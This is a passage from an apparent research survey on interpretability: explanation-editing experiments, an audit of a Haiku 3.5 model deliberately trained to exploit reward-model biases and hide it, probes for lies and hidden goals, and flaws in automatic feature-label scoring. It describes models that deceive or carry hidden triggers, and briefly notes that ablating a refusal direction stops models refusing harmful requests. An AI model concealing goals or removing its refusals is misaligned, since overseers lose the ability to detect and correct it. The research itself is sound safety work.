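The artificial systems show that the objective permits such codes, but they don't show whether the released NLAs use them. Evidence from real NLAs is mixed. On a released one for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto found that the score survived paraphrase but collapsed when content words were hidden, so most of the score seems to depend on the general topic. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Anurin in which explanations written for one model remained usable by another model's reconstructor, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement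 learning. A completely private code wouldn't have worked with another model's reconstructor. Part of the loss could come from conventions that only the original pair shares, and part from real differences between the models.

### Editing an explanation to change what the model does

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and see what the target model does with the resulting activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation.

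They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. If Δ is the difference, the intervention on the activation at the line break is:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit succeeded in about half of attempts, and some of the new lines were odd.

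The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This is the more natural test of the reconstruction view, which holds that the rebuilt activation carries the content. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may therefore lie at another layer or be spread over several tokens, but the reconstruction may also have lost something the model needed.

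In the second experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the system prompt it always gave an odd one. The reward for even numbers did appear in the explanations. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in five explanations of a single token at the end of the reward instruction, then added the average difference to the activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. Every answer was still a number.

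Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the edit from reward to penalty stronger evidence than the poem example. The edited text for the poem contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might only have made that word more likely. The edit from reward to penalty didn't add the word "odd" or any odd number. They conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the situation, and that this belief influenced its choice of number.

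Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. This would show that the altered state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain kind of answer. They add that the edited word only has to move the reconstructor's output to a different region of the activation space, and that the model's answers, not the reconstruction score, showed what the change did.

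The weaker reading is more convincing, because both experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor turns "mouse" and "penalized" into directions that affect the target model much as those words would, which is evidence against an arbitrary code. But inserting "mouse" into a false explanation of some other activation might produce a similar vector. The random vector in the reward experiment is a weak control because it has no meaning. A vector from an edit about an unrelated penalty would be better, because it would show whether any mention of punishment makes the model follow the user's request. The effect is also fragile. The model's choice between odd and even changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

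### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

The audit tests whether explanations help someone find out what is wrong with a model. Its target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

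The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found explanations that mentioned known reward model biases.

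This is a limited gain in usefulness. The auditors still failed in most runs, and NLAs didn't help them find noticeably more of the model's habits. NLAs raised the win rate when the auditor could search all of the training data. They gave no benefit when it could search only the first-stage documents, which included the invented ones, because searching without NLAs usually found the answer there. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs for a later layer named particular biases but not the idea of reward model bias.

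A tool can be useful in an audit without being accurate about each activation, because an auditor can follow up one good lead and ignore several false ones, and the win rate depends only on the final report. The grading rules also gave credit for internal evidence that the model labelled its own behaviour as exploiting such biases, so an explanation containing the right phrase could itself raise the win rate.

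The wins are also harder to treat as evidence about content because the researchers made the verbalizer from the misaligned model itself, which had already learned about the invented study, although they trained the NLA on generic text. When an explanation mentioned reward model biases, the information might have come from the activation or from what the verbalizer had already learned. An auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned may not care which, but only the first would show that the activation represented the biases at that moment.

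Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoided this problem in a simpler case. They used models trained to conceal a secret word, but took each verbalizer from an NLA for the original model, which had never learned the secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the verbalizer the difference. For most of the altered models, the resulting texts included the secret word. The verbalizer must have got the word from the activations, although a single word is much easier to recover than a hidden objective.

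## Whether what a probe reads is what the model uses

Recovering a secret word from an activation shows that the activation carried the word, but not that the model was using it. Similarly, a researcher who trains a probe to predict a property P from a layer's activations can be wrong to conclude that the model represents P. The probe may be reading another property that usually accompanies P, or it may be reading P from information that the rest of the model ignores.

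### A probe that reads a different property

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the learned direction and b sets the threshold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability. With the activation (2, 0, 1) and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the earlier example, w · h is 2. If b is −1, the probability is σ(1), or about 73 per cent. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, so it can produce any direction that sorts the labelled examples correctly, even one unrelated to P.

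Suppose P is "the passage is in French", and a researcher collects 1,000 passages, half of them French:

| | With accented letters | Without |
|---|---|---|
| French | 450 | 50 |
| Not French | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only accented letters scores 90 per cent on French in these passages, because it correctly classifies 450 French passages with accents and 450 non-French passages without them. Testing it on new passages from the same source won't reveal that it detects accents rather than French, because accents predict French equally well there.

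The researcher could instead collect 250 passages for each cell of the table, which makes the two properties independent. The accent probe is then right about 500 of the 1,000 passages, or 50 per cent, which is chance. If the researcher reverses the correlation, so that the properties agree in only 10 per cent of passages, the score falls to 10 per cent. A score far below chance therefore suggests that the probe is tracking a real property that is now negatively correlated with the one it is meant to detect.

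### Control tasks and selectivity

Early researchers worried more that a powerful probe might learn the task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them.

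Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

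Selectivity could also change which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

Later researchers questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the best model for it just memorises words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore doubts that success on a control task comes only from the probe. The random tags depend only on the word, which the activations identify.

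Voita and Titov proposed a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule makes the message longer, so the measure reflects how hard the property is to extract as well as how accurately a probe predicts it.

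Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average in the two models.

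Those figures are differences in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Most recent probe studies use this measure. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way gets 0.

A control task can expose memorisation, but it can't show that the accent probe detects accents rather than French. The probe would do no better than chance on new passages with random labels, so it would look highly selective.

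### Removing what the probe reads

Even a probe that does read P might be reading information that the model never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting information from BERT's final activations and measuring how often it still predicted the right word. They used iterative null space projection, the method described earlier that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes what it reads. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT originally predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly in this test. The results for five of the six properties were:

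| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe detected with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but deleting that information from BERT did not harm its predictions. Probing was less accurate for syntactic role, but deleting that information ruined BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

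The random control matters most for syntactic role. Removing syntactic role meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves very little information, and random deletion was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained the output stage. This fully restored its accuracy for coarse parts of speech, but only to 74 per cent for syntactic role, so the deletion for syntactic role had removed other information too. The evidence that BERT uses coarse parts of speech is much stronger than the evidence that it uses syntactic role.

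In the results above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task.

The earlier cautions about interventions apply to both outcomes of an amnesic test, since the deletion may damage other properties and the model may make up for what it has lost. Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test that replaces what the probe reads instead of deleting it. If h₁ comes from a French passage, h₂ comes from an English one and w has length 1, the new activation is

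h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂) · w) w

This changes the English activation only along the probe's direction. If the output shifts towards French, the direction carries information the model can use, although the shift might come from a dormant pathway, as in the earlier two-entry example.

### Properties that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained models on tasks designed so that a given property was either necessary or useless. The properties included a sentence's tense and whether its subject and object were singular or plural. Probes predicted the property about equally well in both cases, even when the models learned their word representations from scratch.

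They also used artificial strings of characters, for which they could control how closely a property correlated with the right answer. The models encoded the property well above chance even when it occurred at random. A network doesn't have to discard information it doesn't need, so a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use.

This result applies less directly to today's language models, which train by predicting all kinds of text. Tense helps predict the next word of a novel, so we expect a language model to use it at least sometimes. It is still unclear whether the model uses tense in a particular case. It might use tense when it continues a story and ignore it when it adds two numbers, while a probe reads tense equally well in both.

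### The experimenter's decoder and the brain's own reader

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about brain activity. When a person looks at photographs in a scanner, a classifier can often predict from the activity of one brain region whether a photograph shows an animal. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued in 2019 that researchers were relying on a "decoder's dictum", the idea that successfully decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They rejected the dictum because a classifier can exploit any difference in the recording, including ones that no other part of the brain responds to. The neuron in Heemskerk's example would mislead researchers in this way, because the rest of the brain couldn't distinguish its higher firing rates.

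A linear classifier can show that information is available in a convenient form, but not that the brain or model uses it. A common defence of these classifiers is that they resemble how neurons process their inputs. A neuron roughly adds up its inputs with different weights, so a neuron further along could in principle compute whatever a linear classifier computes. The same defence applies to language models, whose later components also begin by taking weighted sums of the activation. But many possible weighted sums are never computed by anything in the brain or the model.

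A better reply, which Ritchie and colleagues also favoured, is to connect the decoder with behaviour. If the brain uses the same information as the classifier, people should be quicker to categorise photographs that the classifier sorts by a wide margin. Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues tested this in 2018. According to Hu and colleagues, the category was decodable across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the images. This narrows down which representations the brain might use, but doesn't prove that it uses them, because an unusually clear photograph could produce both a strong signal and a fast response.

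Despite this criticism, decoders can show researchers where to look. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which information about a task remained decodable after the researchers excluded every neuron that responded selectively to it. Anyone who looked only at single neurons would have missed this. In a neural network, researchers can then intervene far more precisely than in a brain.

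### Whether there is one direction for truth

Probes for truth are a good test of these arguments, because truth has many correlates. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that separate true from false statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. Yet in layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple statements had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, which means they classified true statements as false and vice versa.

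One explanation is that an early-layer probe detects whether the words belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in "Paris is in France", which is true, but also in "Paris is not in France", which is false. Middle-layer probes trained on the same data worked on both simple and negated statements. Accuracy on simple statements did not reveal this difference between layers.

Evidence from more varied data is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes trained on one question-answering dataset transfer poorly to others, and considers whether models encode truth differently for each task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for affirmative statements and the more general one are more consistent in more capable models.

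*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer, and probes trained on lies told under inverted expectations did worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. A narrow probe may therefore transfer poorly even if the model has a general representation of truth, because the narrow training data led the probe to something else.

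The same paper reports that sycophancy and the other types of truth were more closely aligned before the model was trained as a chatbot than after. A probe validated on one version of a model may fail on the next.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. Most of the variation in performance came from the pair of instructions used to create the honest and deceptive training examples. The paper recommends building a probe for each threat. This is sensible for detecting problems, but the need for several probes weakens the claim that any one of them has found the model's representation of deception.

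### Lies, role-play and instructions

A probe for lies is supposed to detect when a model states something it believes to be false, but most training data confound lying with something else. This problem is more basic than the question of what it means for a model to believe something, which I leave aside here.

 Researchers usually obtain lies by telling a model to lie, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction.

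von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception. They asked three models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant.

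Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But every false answer followed a prompt that described a character, and every true one followed the assistant's prompt, so a probe could have been detecting the prompt rather than the truth of the answer. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character's prompt. They also built datasets in which the false answers, rather than the true ones, had a property suspected of correlating with truth. In one, the model had to compute 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false one, "[11]", followed it.

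These are the AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, including a new one that the researchers trained themselves:

| What the probe's training data contrasted | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
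| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe was trained on almost 130,000 replies, by far the most of the eight, but it still ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round on the compliance test. More data doesn't help if it all contains the same correlation. The new probe's perfect score on that test is unsurprising, because its training data included cases where obeying meant giving a false answer. Its result with the characters is better evidence, because they weren't in its training data.

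A probe that passes tests for known correlates can still fail. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for correlates almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. It must have been tracking some other correlate. A probe that follows the character may also be reading something real, such as what the character would hold true, and fail only because the researchers wanted to measure the assistant's view.

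Deception probes can also flag text when nobody is being deceived. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published probes on sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often classified these as deceptive. They may detect falsehood or talk about deception, but they don't isolate an intention to deceive.

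### Lies that come from training

The lies that matter most for safety are those a model tells without being asked to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One model, for example, assumed that the user was female, used feminine forms when translating into French, and denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only denials that the model's written reasoning contradicted.

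They tested a widely used probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and their own "Did you lie?" probe. On lies that a prompt had asked for, the probes' typical balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 and 0.81. On the trained lies, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the published code for calibrating the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent.

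Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, mostly with falsehoods that a reader could identify from the conversation. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that no reader could identify. In one test, two models denied the same hidden goal in the same words, but one was telling the truth and the other was lying. The probe separated the true denials from the lies with an AUROC of 0.995, so it can't have relied on the words.

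Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one. The researchers argue that the model with the 0.63 score didn't believe it had the hidden goal in that context, and its score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but researchers who explain a probe's failures by revising the labels need independent evidence of what the model believes.

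Another possible explanation for the probe's successes is that fine-tuning leaves a trace whenever a conversation touches on the trained goal, and the probe detects that trace instead of a lie. One of the eight models allows a partial check, because it promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to business customers but flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to free users, although both concerned the same goal. A trace of the topic alone therefore wasn't enough to trigger the probe. The AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so the topic may have had some effect on the probe's scores.

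Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probes with a simpler measure. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The model's later layers must therefore be able to distinguish true denials from false ones, because the difference affects its answer. This result doesn't show whether those layers use the same direction as the probe.

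### The strongest case for a probe

A good case starts with test data of a different kind from the training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a test in which a probe trained on lies that a model was told to tell must also detect three other types, including false claims not to know the answer to a dangerous question. The test data should also separate the property from each plausible correlate, as von Klinski and colleagues did with compliance. For the French probe, this means including French text without accents, Portuguese text with them, and English passages about Paris.

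The researcher should use the simplest probe that works and compare it with a control suited to the likely shortcut. Together, these steps can justify the claim that the probe reads P rather than one of the rivals tested. They can't rule out a rival that nobody has thought of, but each different kind of data on which the probe succeeds makes the claim harder to explain away.

Interventions are then needed to connect the probe with the model's behaviour. The best example is a study of refusal by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who took the average activation on requests that a model refuses and subtracted the average on requests it accepts. When they removed the resulting direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general ability tests hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues cite this study as an example to follow when making causal claims, because the researchers predicted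 a specific effect and checked that they hadn't simply damaged the model. The result also answers an objection from Joshi and colleagues, who point out that a probe could predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. If that were the whole explanation, removing the direction would have made no difference.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues note that the best direction for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for changing it, so a probe can be a good detector even if pushing along its direction does nothing. Barez and colleagues describe a case where only detection was needed, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They computed a direction from the difference between answering "yes" and "no" to a question such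 as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, apparently because the triggered activations lay so far from the others that many directions would have separated them. The direction is therefore useful for detection, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it represents danger.

The decisive experiment for French would swap only the component that the probe reads between English and French passages with the same accents and topic. If the model then continued an English passage in French, and equally large changes along random directions didn't have this effect, the probe would meet Harding's conditions of information and use. A comparable experiment for lie probes would shift the activation underlying a false denial along the probe's direction and check whether the denial became an admission of the model's hidden goal. The same shift should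 not produce admissions of goals the model never had.

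## Whether automatic labels name what a feature responds to and what it does

A researcher who trains a probe chooses a property and then looks for a direction that predicts it. In automatic labelling, a sparse autoencoder first supplies the direction, and a language model then proposes a property that fits it. The language model can make much the same kind of mistake as a probe, such as labelling a feature "French" when it tracks accented letters. Researchers could easily miss the error, because an autoencoder may have more than 100,000 features and they can check only a small sample by hand.

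Most scoring methods check whether a feature labeled "French text" is active on French passages. They don't check whether increasing its activation makes the model write French, though the label may suggest this too.

### From the strongest examples to a score

Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record how active a feature is on each token. A language model called the explainer then reads the passages where the feature was most active, and sometimes a few where it was less active, and writes a label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts many of these labels.

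Another language model, the scorer, then tests the label. In simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the scorer reads the label and predicts the feature's activity on every token of some test passages. If a is the real activity and p the predicted activity, the score is their correlation:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

ā and p̄ are averages, and the sums run over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions have exactly the right pattern, and 0 means they have no linear relation to the real activity. Suppose the real activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 8 and 4, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is about 0.87. Doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged, because the score measures the pattern of the predictions and not their scale.

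Simulation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that need less, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects.

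A stored fuzzing run on Neuronpedia may have 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. A scorer that accepted all of them would be right 80 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

### High scores without the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scorer needed the label to achieve it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of them the feature's strongest token was the ninth, exactly in the middle. As a result, the ninth token was nearly always marked in active passages and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring both the label and the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models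 that had scored the labels averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on inactive passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. Another rule only counts the marks, so it avoids this problem. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

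Other labelling systems have similar flaws. In the current version of delphi, an open-source labelling program, every inactive passage has a mark at the same position, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. OpenAI's files for simulation list each neuron's five most active passages first. A rule that predicts activity only on those five has an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels, though GPT-4 had no access to the order.

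These results show that shortcuts exist, but not that the scorers used them. Chen found 16 passages in which the middle token gave the wrong answer. Of these, 11 were active but had no mark in the middle, and 5 were inactive but had one. Each of three language models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages and rejected all 5 inactive ones. This is limited evidence that the scorers weren't relying on the middle token. It is less clear whether they respond to the number of marks, since they tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better.

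Chen also removed the position cue by cutting 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest token could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity over 49 features. When Chen shuffled the labels so that each feature had another's label, the correlation fell to 0.013. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the correlation was 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

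The shuffled control shows that the labels contain real information about when their features are active, and it is much better evidence of this than a high score alone. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activity, although a better scorer might get more out of the same labels. Jev had scored 0.478 on the stored passages for these features, but it ranked the features in a similar order on both sets. Chen therefore showed that the size of a score is weak evidence about the label, but found no proof that the shortcuts distort comparisons between features.

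### Scores that depend on the sample

A feature's score can also depend on chance. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values near 0 mean that the scores reflect almost no lasting differences.

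When different active passages were drawn from the same collection of text, this measure never exceeded 0.35 for any of four scoring methods on two models, and it was about 0 for simulation. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation score but changed its fuzzing score a great deal, which is a bad sign for fuzzing because the reworded label means the same thing.

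Scores averaged over many features were much steadier and can still be useful for describing a whole autoencoder, but a single score from a single draw is weak evidence about one feature's label.

An average can also hide which features have bad labels. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the total activity were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. If each feature counts equally, good labels on thousands of rarely active features can outweigh bad labels on the few that dominate an analysis.

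Labels for rarely active features are hard to test for a different reason. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about one token in 10,000. About 90 per cent of random 1,000-token samples would include neither topic, so they couldn't test a label. Choosing passages where the feature is active solves this, but if they all mention Socrates, the label "Socrates" will pass even though it leaves out Los Angeles.

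### Good labels for untrained networks

If a scorer uses the label and the sample is large enough, a high score is evidence that the label fits the feature's activity, but it doesn't show that the model learned the property. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A Llama model then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

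In many settings, features from the random networks had fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Fuzzing scores fell to about chance only in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. Without it, a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers preserve enough of that list for an autoencoder to pick out the word. Features from random networks were active on fewer distinct tokens than features from trained networks, which covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word 'however'" could therefore be true of a feature in a network that has learned nothing.

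Success at identifying a word is weak evidence of what the network has learned, as with the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used to test probes. On Harding's view, a good label for a random network's feature would at most satisfy the information condition. Heap and colleagues' result casts the least doubt on labels for abstract properties that no small set of words could reveal.

### One label for 101 features

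Even an accurate label may not distinguish its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) studied labels that human experts had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels between them, and 82.1 per cent shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers.

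The experts' notes show that some of these features were active on plural nouns in algebra and others in scientific writing, while some predicted words such as "are" and "were". Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

The same label can be correct for more than one feature, since two layers can both have a feature for plural nouns. But a shared label doesn't show that several experiments concern the same feature, or that changing one "plural nouns" feature will have the effect of changing another. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more, but hasn't tested this. The most common labels in this collection nearly all concern grammatical number or gender, so a random sample of features might overlap less.

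Detection can't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because two features that are active on the same passages and have the same label receive the same score. McCann suggests comparing each feature with others that are active on similar text. The scorer would read one passage that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only the other, and say which fits the label better. A label that fits both equally would score about 0.5. McCann hasn't run this test. Another proposal, which needs less computation, divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would turn a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" into 0.009, which seems too harsh because it treats a true but general label almost like a false one.

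### Testing the labels in Serbian

An explainer generalises a label from a few passages, which may all be in one language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels still hold when the language changes but the meaning doesn't. Serbian is useful for this because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss.

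Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences from news, children's reference and travel texts, each in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each version. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4 per cent of the English ones, 9 per cent of the Russian and 29 per cent of the Serbian, usually by changing one to three words. For comparison, every sentence also had an unrelated partner of similar length in the same language and script.

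The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features at each layer. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of every sentence and measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If two sentences each activate 15 features and share 8, the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36.

English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average feature overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. The same Serbian sentence written in two different scripts had an overlap of 0.73. Many features must therefore respond to something closer to meaning than to particular words or letters.

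Karne then selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Their Neuronpedia labels, written by Claude Sonnet, had to describe a topic or meaning, not a language or surface pattern. A miss is a case where such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence. These are the percentages of misses:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
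|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
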